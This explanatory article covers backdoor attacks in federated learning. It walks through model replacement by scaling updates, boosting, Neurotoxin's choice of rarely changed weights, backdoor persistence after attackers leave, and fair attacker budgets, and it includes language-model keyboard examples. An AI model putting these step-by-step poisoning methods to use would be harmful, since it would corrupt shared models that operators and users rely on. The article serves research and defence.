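# Model poisoning and data poisoning in federated learning, and why task-specific backdoors are hard to detect

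## What does a client control in federated learning, and what does the server see?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to hand over. Each party (a client) trains the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model (an update). The server combines the updates into a new version of the shared model (the global model) and sends it out for the next cycle. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Their clients were phones and tablets, but a client can also be an organisation. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, mention hospitals that train on their medical records and banks that train fraud detectors together.

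Federated learning keeps the raw data with the clients and lets every client influence a model that all the others will use. A malicious client can corrupt its training data (data poisoning) or tamper with the training process or the update itself (model poisoning). Some attackers only want to make the model worse. Others want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that affects one subtask they choose while the model otherwise works normally. Backdoors are hard to detect, in large part because the server observes so little during training.

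### One round on a phone keyboard

Next-word prediction on a keyboard suits federated learning because no one has to label the training examples. The word a person typed next is the right answer for the words before it. Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, was an early adopter. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) report in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* that Google has used federated learning for the keyboard's next-word predictions and automatic corrections, among other features.

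A round starts when the server picks a random subset of the phones. For a realistic mobile system Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, suggest ten million phones or more, with 100 to 1,000 of them selected per round. The server sends each selected phone the current global model. The phone then goes through its owner's text in small batches, and after each batch it shifts the model's weights (the numbers that determine the model's predictions) a little in the direction that makes the words actually typed more probable. After one or more passes it has a local model that fits its owner somewhat better than the global model did. It subtracts the global model from the local one and sends off the difference. The server averages the differences and adds the result to the global model. This rule is federated averaging, and Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues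 (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write it as follows:

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t))

Here t is the round number, and G(t) is the global model at the start of that round, written as one long list of weights. L_i is client i's local model after training, so L_i − G(t) is that client's update. The sum runs over the m clients that the server selected for this round. The denominator n is the number of all clients in the system, selected or not. The server's operator sets the global learning rate, η.

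The sum is divided by n even though only m clients sent models, and η compensates for this. If η = n/m, the factor in front of the sum becomes 1/m, the old G(t) cancels, and the new global model is the average of the local models. If η = 1, with ten million phones and 1,000 selected, the global model moves one ten-thousandth of the way towards that average. For any η, a client can influence the result only through its own term in the sum.

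The original algorithm of McMahan and colleagues instead weights each client by its number of training examples, so someone who types more has more influence. The server has to trust the number each client reports, and a compromised client can lie about it to gain influence, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*.

Averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks can give a usable model if the networks started from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the two started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either network. Federated averaging relies on this, since every selected client starts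 the round from the same G(t).

Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe federated models as continuously updated throughout their deployment. A malicious client therefore has repeated chances to be selected for training.

### Why honest clients disagree

No phone's text is a fair sample of what everyone types. One owner writes to colleagues about invoices, another to friends about football, and one may type fifty times as much as the other. Such data is called heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). If all the text were pooled and distributed to the phones at random, the model's error on any one phone would, on average, equal its error on the whole. With heterogeneous data, the error on one phone can be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the overall error. The mix of clients available for training also changes with the time of day because, as McMahan and colleagues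 point out, speakers of American and British English plug in their phones at different hours.

Much of the reason to use federated learning is to train on heterogeneous data, since people write chat messages quite differently from the public text that a company could collect in a data centre. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, local models trained on such data overfit their small datasets, drift away from the global model and do poorly on the task as a whole, and their weights differ considerably between clients. Averaging them still produces an accurate model because these differences cancel out. The server should therefore expect honest updates to differ from one another.

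### What secure aggregation reveals and hides

A client's update can reveal the text it was trained on. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) explain in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that common language model designs contain at least one weight per vocabulary word that changes only if that word occurs in the training text, so anyone who reads the update can identify words in the text by checking which of these weights changed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) demonstrated attacks of this general kind on Gboard's next-word model. They recovered, with high accuracy, the words a user had typed, and largely their order. Neither training in small batches nor adding noise on the phone prevented this.

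The averaging formula uses only the sum of the updates, though, so the server doesn't need to see each one. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only that sum. In its simplest form, each pair of phones agrees on a random mask, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two phones hold the numbers 5 and 9, their shared mask is 37, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first phone sends 5 + 37 = 42. The second sends 9 − 37 = −28, which wraps around to 72. Each number alone looks random, but they add up to 114, which wraps around to 14, the correct sum. The full protocol does this for every pair of phones and every weight. The phones also hold shares of one another's secrets, so that the server can remove leftover masks when up to a third of the phones drop out midway.

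In the keyboard example, the server can see that at least one phone in the round typed a certain word, but not which phone. It also can't see the size or direction of any individual update, which makes malicious updates harder to find.

In their 2016 analysis of this protocol, Bonawitz and colleagues assume that all users follow it honestly and that the server may be curious or may lie. A fuller version stays secure, according to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), even if an adversary controls up to a third of the devices and sees everything that happens on the server. "Secure" here means that honest clients' updates stay private. The arithmetic includes no check on where a number came from. If the first phone in the example submits 50 where honest training would have given 5, the masks still cancel and the server gets 59.

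Without secure aggregation, the server would see each client's update separately, but it still would not see the text or the training that produced the update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted in 2018 that existing frameworks did not check whether clients had trained correctly.

### What each attacker can change

Data poisoning and model poisoning differ in what the attacker can control. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data, but the training software runs as intended. If the model learns from what people type on their phone keyboards, the attacker needs little more than a phone and some text to type. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training or alters the update before the client sends it, for instance by using malware to take over the phone's training software.

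| What the attacker can change | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| The client's examples and labels | Yes | Yes |
| The number of examples the client reports | Only by adding or deleting examples | Yes, at will |
| The learning rate, the number of passes, the error that training minimises | No | Yes |
| The weights in the update | Only through the data | Yes, directly |
| The server's averaging rule | No | No |
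| The data and training of honest clients | No | No |

A model poisoner can do everything a data poisoner can, and can also change methods from one round to the next. Nguyen and colleagues found that most published backdoor attacks combine the two, first poisoning the client's data and then manipulating the model trained on it.

Which of these capabilities a client has depends on where training takes place, and that recently changed for Gboard. In the older system, as Daly and colleagues describe it, phones computed the training step themselves and secure aggregation protected what they sent. In the new system, now in production, phones upload encrypted training data, and Google runs the training inside trusted execution environments (hardware that isolates a computation and can prove to outsiders which program it is running). Google still calls this federated learning, under a 2024 definition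 based on privacy principles rather than on which machine does the training. The change was made for privacy, speed and accuracy, and its effect on poisoning has to be inferred. Model poisoning by a client, as defined here, should no longer be possible because phones don't compute updates, but a phone can presumably still upload poisoned text. Most research on attacks concerns the older design, in which clients train locally, and the keyboard in the rest of the discussion also works that way.

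### What the attacker wants

The other distinction is one of aim. An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy or to keep training from settling at all. A task-specific backdoor is meant to change the model's behaviour on one subtask and leave the main task (predicting the next word, say) intact. Either aim can go with either capability:

| | Untargeted attack | Task-specific backdoor |
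|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A client shuffles the labels of its training examples at random | A client labels its pictures of green cars "bird" |
| Model poisoning | A client sends random numbers in place of its update | A client trains its model to complete "my favorite restaurant is" with one restaurant's name, then enlarges the update so that it survives averaging |

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a recent survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), gives random label shuffling as an example of an untargeted attack. The keyboard has no separate labels to shuffle, so the equivalent would be gibberish. The green cars example appears in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, and the restaurant example is from Sun and colleagues. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges an update until the average becomes the attacker's own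 model.

Authors use these terms differently. Sun and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning and targeted from untargeted attacks, but use "backdoor attack" only for targeted model poisoning, although poisoned data can also create a backdoor. Some authors use "model poisoning" only for untargeted attacks. It helps to check which kinds of attack each paper covers before comparing their numbers.

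### Triggers

A trigger is the feature of an input that activates the backdoor. A pixel-pattern trigger is a mark that someone must add to the input, such as a small cross in the corner of a digital image. During training, the attacker adds the mark to some images and gives them a wrong label. The trained model then assigns that label to any image with the mark. Nguyen and colleagues call these backdoors artificial.

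Semantic triggers occur in inputs that nobody has altered. For example, a backdoored image classifier labels every green car a bird, or a backdoored keyboard suggests the attacker's word whenever someone types a certain sentence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider semantic triggers more powerful than pixel patterns because ordinary users activate them without the attacker's help. To use a pixel pattern, the attacker has to poison the training and also alter the input, and someone who can alter inputs could often fool a clean model anyway by adding a perturbation computed to mislead it.

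In this scheme, a trigger counts as semantic if nobody has to edit the digital input. A special hat that only the attacker owns qualifies, because the camera records it like anything else. The attacker can therefore choose between a backdoor that strangers will set off and one that stays inactive until the attacker appears wearing the hat.

### Two measures of success

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output:

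attack success rate = (triggered inputs that get the attacker's output) / (all triggered inputs tested)

Main-task accuracy is the same kind of fraction for normal inputs:

main-task accuracy = (normal inputs that get the correct output) / (all normal inputs tested)

If a tester enters the trigger sentence in 1,000 different contexts and the keyboard offers the attacker's word in 900 of them, the attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is 90%. Nguyen and colleagues count most attacks as successful only when both this rate and the keyboard's accuracy on ordinary text are high, because people would notice a backdoor that ruined the keyboard. A defence should lower the attack success rate without lowering accuracy on ordinary text.

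The attack success rate needs a baseline. If people often type the attacker's word at that point anyway, a model trained without the attack will sometimes suggest it, and only the excess over that rate is due to the attack.

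## How can one client's update plant a backdoor, and why does it last?

The obvious way to plant a backdoor is to train on some wrong labels and otherwise follow the training protocol. Suppose an attacker wants the global model to classify green cars as birds. The malicious client adds some green cars labelled "bird" to its correctly labelled pictures, trains on the mixture and sends the update. The correctly labelled pictures help limit the error to green cars. With too few of them, the model may classify almost everything as a bird.

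The client's local model now contains the backdoor, but the server averages this client's update with many honest ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this naive attack as their baseline and found that averaging cancels most of the malicious contribution and that the global model quickly loses the rest. The attacker makes slow progress if the server selects the malicious client often, and fails if the server selects it only once. The same update would succeed immediately in distributed training where the server applies each participant's update directly to the shared model instead of averaging the updates.

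### Model replacement

An attacker who knows that the server will divide the update can multiply it first. The attacker wants to replace the current global model G(t) with a model X in this round. X must contain the backdoor and do the main task about as well as G(t). To get X, the attacker starts from G(t), like every other client, and trains on the mixture of ordinary and mislabelled examples.

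Let H be the sum of the honest updates in this round and U the update that the malicious client sends. The averaging rule is then

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n)(H + U)

where n is the number of clients in the system and η is the global learning rate. The attacker wants the next global model to be X, so X goes on the left:

X = G(t) + (η/n)(H + U)

Subtract G(t) from both sides and multiply by n/η:

(n/η)(X − G(t)) = H + U

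Then solve for the malicious update:

U = (n/η)(X − G(t)) − H

A client that sent exactly this U would turn the global model into exactly X, whatever the honest clients did. The client can't compute it, though, because it doesn't know the honest updates of the current round. Here the attacker relies on the same fact that makes federated averaging work on heterogeneous data. Once the global model is close to convergence (the point where further training hardly improves it), the honest updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data, and they nearly cancel. So H ≈ 0, and

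U ≈ (n/η)(X − G(t))

In the naive attack, the client sends the update X − G(t). Model replacement differs only in that the client multiplies this update by the scaling factor n/η.

This factor depends on η. With plain averaging (η = n/m), it equals m, the number of clients selected per round. For the keyboard with ten million phones, the factor is 1,000 with plain averaging and ten million if η = 1. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a factor of 100 in both of their main experiments. The image task had 100 clients and η = 1, and the text task had about 80,000 clients and η = 800.

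An example with one weight, n = 100 and η = 1 shows what the multiplication does. The weight is 0.50 in the global model and 0.80 in the attacker's model, and the honest updates cancel exactly.

| | Update sent | Change in the global weight | New global weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 0.30 | 0.30/100 = 0.003 | 0.503 |
| Scaled by 100 | 30 | 30/100 = 0.30 | 0.80 |

An unscaled update moves the global weight only 1% of the way to the attacker's target. Even if the server selected this client for 100 consecutive rounds and honest clients never pushed the weight back, it would cover only 63% of the distance. The scaled update covers the full distance in one round. It corresponds to a local model with this weight at 30.5. That model would be useless, but nobody will run it, and the update only has to produce the intended global weight after the server's division.

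Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on next-word prediction with Reddit posts, where each user counted as a client. The server selected one malicious client in one round. The attack success rate jumped to almost 100%, and main-task accuracy did not suffer. A single update could also carry ten backdoors, each pairing a trigger sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", with a last word chosen by the researchers. After one round, the global model gave the chosen word at least 90% of the time for every sentence, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%. The image results deserve a little more caution than the text results, because the researchers held back only three photographs for each image backdoor and tested on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. Three photographs are weak evidence of how the backdoor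 would work on green cars in general.

Later experiments support the basic result. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of backdoor attacks by cooperating clients that also includes new experiments, repeated the scaled attack on CIFAR-10. With updates scaled for full replacement, attack success rates were 90 to 98% right after the last malicious update. In one of five runs with a single scaled update, however, the model's outputs stopped being finite numbers in the round of the attack, so sending an update many times the normal size can evidently break the model as well as backdoor it.

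### When the assumptions fail

The attacker's formula is exact only if the honest updates cancel and the attacker knows n and η.

Early in training, honest updates don't cancel out, because all clients are still learning the same things, such as frequent words or simple shapes. In the example, suppose nine honest clients each lower the weight by 0.5. Then H = −4.5, and the new global weight is 0.50 − 0.045 + 0.30 = 0.755 instead of 0.80. This error is small for one weight, but a backdoor depends on many weights, and the honest clients will probably push in the same direction again in the next round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that model replacement works in any round, though better late in training. But Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, say that model replacement is ineffective before convergence.

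If the attacker guesses n/η wrongly, the result is usually still good enough. With honest updates that cancel and a scaling factor γ, the averaging rule becomes

G(t+1) = G(t) + (γη/n)(X − G(t))

so the global model moves a fraction γη/n of the way to X. With γ = 50 in the example, the weight ends up at 0.65, halfway. The attack success rate need not be half as high, though. In the text experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, it was already high with factors below 100, and factors above 100 did not ruin the global model's accuracy on ordinary text. An attacker who knows neither n nor η therefore has a wide target. By raising the factor from one selection to the next and testing each new global model for the backdoor, the attacker can also find a suitable value by trial, provided the server selects the client several times.

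Partial scaling also makes the attacker's update look less odd to a server that can inspect it, because the update is smaller and the local model it implies does better on the main task.

Several malicious clients in the same round have to coordinate. If four of them each sent the full update of 30, the global weight would rise by 1.20 and overshoot to 1.70. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the clients split the update so that their shares combined to produce one backdoored model. In the example, each would send 7.5 instead of the 30 a lone attacker needs. Under secure aggregation, the server receives the same sum whether one client sends the full update or four split it.

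All of this also assumes that the server accepts updates of any size. Norm clipping shrinks every update that exceeds a fixed bound, so the attacker can no longer scale an update freely and must spread the attack over more clients or more rounds.

### Boosting only the malicious part

Bhagoji and colleagues worked on a similar attack at around the same time, and they call the multiplication explicit boosting. They tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing and footwear. They divided the 60,000 training pictures at random among ten clients, all of which took part in every round. One client was malicious, and its only aim was to make the global model classify one particular sandal as a sneaker.

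In the simplest version, the malicious client trains on that one picture with the label "sneaker" and multiplies its update by ten, because the update counts for a tenth of the average. The global model gave "sneaker" a probability of 0.63 after two rounds, 0.93 after three, and 0.99 after four. It still reached good accuracy on the other pictures.

That client contributed nothing to the main task, and its local model performed badly on that task. In more refined versions of the attack, the client also trains on its honest share of the data but boosts only the malicious part of its update. Model replacement, by contrast, multiplies the whole update, including what the client has learned about clothing in general.

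Whether the attacker scales its whole update or only the malicious part matters most while honest clients' updates still agree. Suppose all ten clients would move a certain weight by the same amount d to improve on the main task, so the average is also d. If one client multiplies its whole update by ten, the average becomes (9d + 10d)/10 = 1.9d, nearly twice the correct step. If it multiplies only the malicious part, the step for the main task remains d. Close to convergence d is tiny, so model replacement can scale the whole update with little effect on the main task. In their own setting, Bhagoji and colleagues found that boosting an entire update trained on mislabelled data hurt the global model's performance.

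The attack slows down when the client alternates between boosted malicious training and honest training. The probability of "sneaker" was only 0.34 after three rounds and 0.88 after four.

Bhagoji and colleagues also found a partial substitute for assuming that H ≈ 0. The malicious client can estimate the honest updates from how the global model has changed since the client last took part, and account for them in its training. In the simplest attack, this raised the probability after two rounds from 0.63 to 0.82, but it made almost no difference by the fourth round.

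Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the boosting attack changes the label of only one randomly picked image, that it needs the malicious client in every round to maintain the effect, and that it does not converge on large networks. The first objection seems right to me by the definitions used here, because the attack has no trigger and the model would still classify a different sandal as a sandal. The malicious client also took part throughout the test, so we can't tell how long the wrong label would have lasted without it. The test does show that one client out of ten can force a specific error within a few rounds of the start of training, when model replacement is weakest.

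### Why honest training erases a backdoor

A malicious client can't choose when the server selects it, and on a system with millions of phones it may be selected only once. After that, only honest clients train the model. Their data almost never contain the trigger, so training does nothing to preserve the backdoor, while every round changes some of the weights that the backdoor depends on. Neural networks generally lose an old skill when they train only on a new one. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues treat the fading of a backdoor as a case of it.

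*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) uses a single weight to explain how honest updates can erase a backdoor. Suppose the attacker's whole backdoor consists of raising that weight from 0.50 to 0.80. If the main task also uses the weight, an honest update may push it back down and erase the backdoor in any round, so the backdoor's chance of surviving falls over time. For illustration, if the chance of erasure is 5% per round, the backdoor is more likely gone than not after 14 rounds. If the chance is 1%, this takes 69 rounds. An attacker therefore gains a lot by finding weights that honest clients seldom change.

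A backdoor with a rare trigger lasts almost automatically in a word-prediction model. In the model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, 94% of the weights were word embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a word. A client updates these only for words in its own text, so the weights behind a trigger sentence that nobody else types keep roughly the values the attacker gave them.

The durations in the 2018 experiments fit this account. The researchers followed each backdoor for 95 rounds after the single malicious update. Text backdoors faded faster if the trigger was a common phrase, such as "like driving", or if the attacker's word was rare, such as "Jeep". Even with both, the backdoor worked for more than 20 rounds. Among the image backdoors, the one for cars in front of a striped wall lasted longer than the one for green cars. The researchers suspect this is because green cars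 are closer to what honest clients have in their data. Their set-up also favoured the attacker, since no honest client had pictures with the backdoor feature. They acknowledge that the global model forgets the backdoor faster when honest clients have similar pictures.

The success rate of the image backdoors dropped soon after the attack, then climbed again without any further malicious update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker training in small steps, which produces a backdoored model very close to the old global model. Most of the models immediately around the backdoored one lack the backdoor, and the first honest updates move the global model to one of these. But because the attack has already moved the global model in the direction of the backdoor, later training is likely to bring it to another model that has the backdoor. A defender who tests the model a few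 rounds after an attack and finds nothing could therefore be seeing a temporary dip.

How long a backdoor lasts depends heavily on when it is planted. The researchers planted the "pasta from Astoria" backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. When they planted it very early, it soon disappeared, because the honest updates were large, agreed with one another and overwrote the weights that encoded it. It tended to last a long time if they planted it after the first 1,000 rounds, when the honest updates mostly cancelled and the combined update hardly disturbed those weights. This cancellation also helps the attacker plant the backdoor, because it makes the replacement accurate. Because a deployed model keeps training long after it has converged, most of an attacker's opportunities come in this late phase.

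### Neurotoxin

Zhang and colleagues designed the Neurotoxin attack to make backdoors last. In ordinary training, most of the change in any round falls on a small number of weights. The attacker uses the global model's change in the previous round to predict which weights honest clients will change next, and plants the backdoor only in the others. Because honest clients seldom change those weights, the attack can work even with common triggers, not only with rare ones that seldom appear in honest clients' data.

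The more weights the attacker rules out, the harder the backdoor is to plant, and beyond a certain point its durability starts to fall.

Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's durability by its lifespan, the number of rounds the attack success rate stays above 50% after the attacker last takes part. They tested ten combinations of dataset, network and trigger. The server used norm clipping in every test, so the attacker could not rely on one very large update and instead took part in at least 40 rounds, with one malicious client in each. The baseline was the same attack without the restriction on weights. In the Reddit tests below, the trigger was a phrase about people's skin colour and the output the attacker wanted was an insult.

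| Trigger and clients per round | Baseline lifespan | Neurotoxin lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Three words, 10 clients | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| Two words, 10 clients | 54 rounds | 93 rounds |
| One word, 10 clients | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |
| Three words, 100 clients | 56 rounds | 154 rounds |

Zhang and colleagues found that Neurotoxin backdoors lasted two to five times as long as the baseline in most cases. The gain was smaller when the trigger was a rarer phrase about roads in particular places, because the baseline already lasted longer. Shorter, more common triggers reduce the baseline's lifespan but have little effect on Neurotoxin's. A single everyday word is a worrying trigger on a keyboard because anyone may type it. In the test with 100 clients per round, only 150 of the 300,000 updates that went into the model were malicious.

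One of their side results supports the explanation. When the server added a little random noise to all weights, the baseline backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13, and Neurotoxin's fell from 70 to 41. The noise hurt Neurotoxin more because honest updates had barely changed the weights it used, whereas they had been changing the baseline's weights all along.

More recent tests are less favourable to Neurotoxin. Lian and colleagues gave one malicious client an adapted version of it and compared that client with a plain attacker on six combinations of image dataset and network. The adapted version did worse in all six, sometimes only slightly. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network, its success rate was 8.3 percentage points lower when the attack ended and 3.8 points lower after 100 honest rounds. In relative terms the two backdoors faded at about the same speed, so the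 restriction did not visibly improve durability. Lian and colleagues warn that their adaptation may underperform the tuned original. They also tested only images, with a client that the server picked at random for a total of about 20 rounds, whereas the results in the table above come from text and from attackers with more turns. Neurotoxin's advantage probably depends on the task more than the 2022 paper suggested.

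### How much is left after the attacker leaves

An attack success rate measured while malicious updates are still coming in doesn't measure how long the backdoor lasts. Lian and colleagues call this rate "exposure" and use "persistence" only for success after the last malicious update. Of the 19 studies they reviewed, 12 report no figure for persistence.

Their own experiments each had 100 clients, with ten selected per round, and began with a clean model that had already had a good deal of training. The trigger was a pattern of four small bars in a corner of the picture, and the malicious clients did not scale their updates. In the main setting, the attack period lasted 200 rounds, and the server selected malicious clients at random like any others. In a second setting, the malicious clients took part in every round of a 20-round attack period, which gives the same expected number of malicious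 updates. Both settings ended with 100 rounds of purely honest training. Each cell below gives the average attack success rate at the end of the attack period and after those 100 rounds.

| Dataset and network | One client, 200 rounds | Four clients, 200 rounds | Four clients, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% → 17.2% | 87.0% → 53.2% | 92.0% → 32.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network | 29.9% → 19.0% | 94.4% → 79.3% | 98.5% → 43.7% |
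| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected network | 63.9% → 62.3% | 97.8% → 96.1% | 99.8% → 85.1% |

Backdoors in federated learning fade at different rates, and the type of network makes a surprising difference. On the same clothing pictures, the fully connected network (a simpler design in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer) kept nearly all of the backdoor after the longer attack, while the convolutional network lost a noticeable part of it.

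In all three rows, the short, concentrated attack reached a higher peak and lost more afterwards. *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different attack. After continuous poisoning stopped, the success rate settled below 25% within 53 rounds. After sparse, gradual poisoning, this took 250 rounds, and in the most persistent configuration the rate never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds that followed. The rate fell quickly while it was above 40% and very slowly below that. An attacker who can wait seems to do better by spreading malicious updates out than by concentrating them. In the experiments of Lian and colleagues, though, the longer attack also gave the global model 180 more rounds of training before the attacker left. Backdoors last longer in models closer to convergence, so the schedule may not explain the whole difference.

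Repetition also helps a backdoor last when the attacker scales the updates. In the rerun of the scaled attack on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate after 100 honest rounds was 22.8 percentage points higher when four malicious clients each sent one scaled update than when one client sent a single update. One client that sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the four-client result.

Researchers testing their own attacks report the longest durations. Lian and colleagues cite a 2024 attack called FCBA, which after 120 honest rounds retained a success rate of 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that adjusts the trigger during training and separates the backdoor from the main task. Malicious clients took part in the first 400 rounds of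 training on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data and then left. The attack's success rate remained stable for more than 1,000 rounds, while those of Neurotoxin and a simple pixel-pattern attack gradually declined. However, 400 rounds of access is far more than the single update used in the 2018 attack.

How long a backdoor must last depends on when users get the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round, which is reasonable if each new global model goes straight to users. If the operator trains for months and then releases one version, the backdoor has to survive until the release. Zhang and colleagues point out that a little further training on clean data erased the backdoors of earlier attacks.

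Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, propose a defence that relies on honest training to wear away backdoors. The model's owner picks outside trainers at random, one per step, and verifies about 10% of the steps to catch and penalise malicious trainers. In their analysis, the attacker's chance of success falls towards zero over time, provided the attacker does not know when training will end. An attacker who knew could poison the last few steps before release, leaving honest training no time to undo them. The system does not average updates, so these figures do not carry over to federated averaging.

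## How much stronger is model poisoning than data poisoning?

Model poisoning is at least as strong as data poisoning when the attacker controls the same clients, because a model poisoner can send any update that a data poisoner can. Suppose a data poisoner types bad text into a phone, and the phone's unmodified software turns that text into an update. A model poisoner who controls the same phone can train on the same text in the same way and send the identical update. The model poisoner can also send updates that no text would produce, such as one multiplied by 1,000.

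Bhagoji and colleagues therefore say that model poisoning subsumes dirty-label data poisoning, in which the attacker puts wrong labels on training examples. But the argument concerns the best possible attack, so a particular model-poisoning method can still be less effective than data poisoning. It also assumes that both attackers control the same clients. Taking over a phone's training software is harder than typing on the phone, so a data poisoner may be able to use many more phones. Whether the extra phones make up for the weaker attack depends on the size of the gap, which can only be measured by experiment. The gap also determines how much defenders gain from trusted hardware that takes training out of the clients' hands, since such hardware limits attackers to data poisoning.

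### The first comparisons

Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared model replacement with a data-poisoning baseline on CIFAR-10 and on Reddit posts. The CIFAR-10 task had 100 clients, and the server picked ten at random each round. Each malicious client trained on 640 ordinary photographs, the same number as an honest client, plus nearly all the photographs with the backdoor feature (27 green cars, for example). The Reddit task had 83,293 clients, with 100 per round, and each malicious client trained on 1,000 altered sentences. Only the model poisoners scaled their updates, by a factor of 100. The researchers varied the share of malicious clients and averaged the attack success rate over 100 rounds.

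On CIFAR-10, a model poisoner who controlled 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner who controlled 20%. On the Reddit dataset, reaching an average success rate of 50% took 0.01% of the clients with model poisoning and 2.5% with data poisoning. The gap was widest in the single-round attack, where data poisoning failed to plant a backdoor.

Data poisoning also failed with a pixel-pattern trigger. Its success rate stayed at 10%, which is chance level because a tenth of the pictures were birds. Model replacement planted this backdoor, but the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary photographs to train it, about 30 times as many as an honest client had.

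The paper's Reddit figures are inconsistent. Model poisoning needed 0.01% of the 83,293 clients and data poisoning needed 2.5%, which is about 8 clients against 2,080. But the introduction gives 8 against 400, and 400 is only about 0.5%. Data poisoning therefore needed either 50 or 250 times as many clients as model poisoning, depending on which part of the paper is right.

The figure of 8 is a little puzzling. If the server picks clients at random, it will pick one of those eight about once in 100 rounds. Even a backdoor that worked perfectly and never faded would average only about 36% over the 100 rounds, because it would often be inserted late or not at all. The published 50% may be a rough reading of a curve, or the selection may not have been purely random. Either way, the Reddit result supports little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

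Bhagoji and colleagues also tried data poisoning in the ten-client setting of their boosting attack. The malicious client added 1,000 copies of the chosen sandal image, labelled "sneaker", to its training data. In a second version, it added a little random noise to each copy. Neither version affected how the global model classified the sandal. In earlier work on ordinary training with pooled data, around 50 poisoned examples had caused such errors.

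### Four attackers against one

One attack may appear stronger than another only because it used more resources. Lian and colleagues found that researchers studying distributed backdoor attacks had made such unequal comparisons for years. Xie and colleagues introduced these attacks in 2020. Several malicious clients split a trigger among themselves. If the trigger is a pattern of four bars, four clients each train on pictures that show a different bar, and the attacker later uses the whole pattern. Xie and colleagues reported that this made the backdoor more effective, more persistent and harder to detect than when one client trained on the whole trigger.

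But that compares four clients with one. The four send more poisoned updates and have more weight in the average, which could explain the advantage even if splitting the trigger did nothing. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of coordinated attacks and found none that compared a split trigger with a whole trigger used by the same malicious clients. They also looked at 15 later papers that use the distributed attack as a test case, four of which omit the number of clients that carried it out. A 2025 benchmark called BackFed used equal shares of malicious clients, and in its tests the split trigger was weaker.

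To make comparisons fair, Lian and colleagues define an attacker budget with five parts:

B = (|M|, U, P, Ω, Q)

|M| is the number of malicious clients, U the number of malicious updates they submit and P the number of poisoned samples behind those updates. Ω is the total weight of the updates in the server's averages, and Q is the number of trigger pixels in all the poisoned samples together. A split trigger can't match a whole one on every part. With equal numbers of updates and samples, four clients with one bar each put only a quarter as many trigger pixels into their pictures. The researchers therefore ran some comparisons with equal samples and others with equal pixels.

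Their main addition was a group of four malicious clients that all used the whole trigger. In each comparison, the groups had the same data and the same sequence of selected clients. The results below are averages over five repetitions of the 200-round setting described earlier, using CIFAR-10 and the image network VGG-11.

| Malicious clients | Trigger in each poisoned picture | Success at the end of the attack | Success after 100 honest rounds |
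|---|---|---|---|
| One | Whole | 46.3% | 23.7% |
| Four | Whole | 81.1% | 60.8% |
| Four | One bar out of four | 75.4% | 44.3% |

Using four clients instead of one added 34.8 percentage points, and splitting the trigger among the four subtracted 5.7. Someone who compared only one client with a whole trigger and four clients with a split one would see a net gain of 29.1 points and wrongly credit it to the split. After the honest rounds, the extra clients added 37.1 points and the split subtracted 16.5.

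The study included 875 training runs. Adding malicious clients raised the success rate in every repetition of all 30 conditions that tested this, with average increases ranging from 7.5 to 83.4 points. When both groups had the same chance to tune their training, splitting the trigger changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. With equal numbers of trigger pixels, splitting the trigger in the original layout had no consistent effect.

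The researchers also tried the split trigger in their rerun of the scaled attack, in which four clients strike one after another. After 100 honest rounds, its success rate was still 8.5 points higher than that of a single strike by one client, consistent with the 2020 paper, but 12.8 points lower than that of four clients using the whole trigger. One client that struck four times nearly matched the four clients using the whole trigger, so the advantage came from repeated strikes rather than from splitting the trigger.

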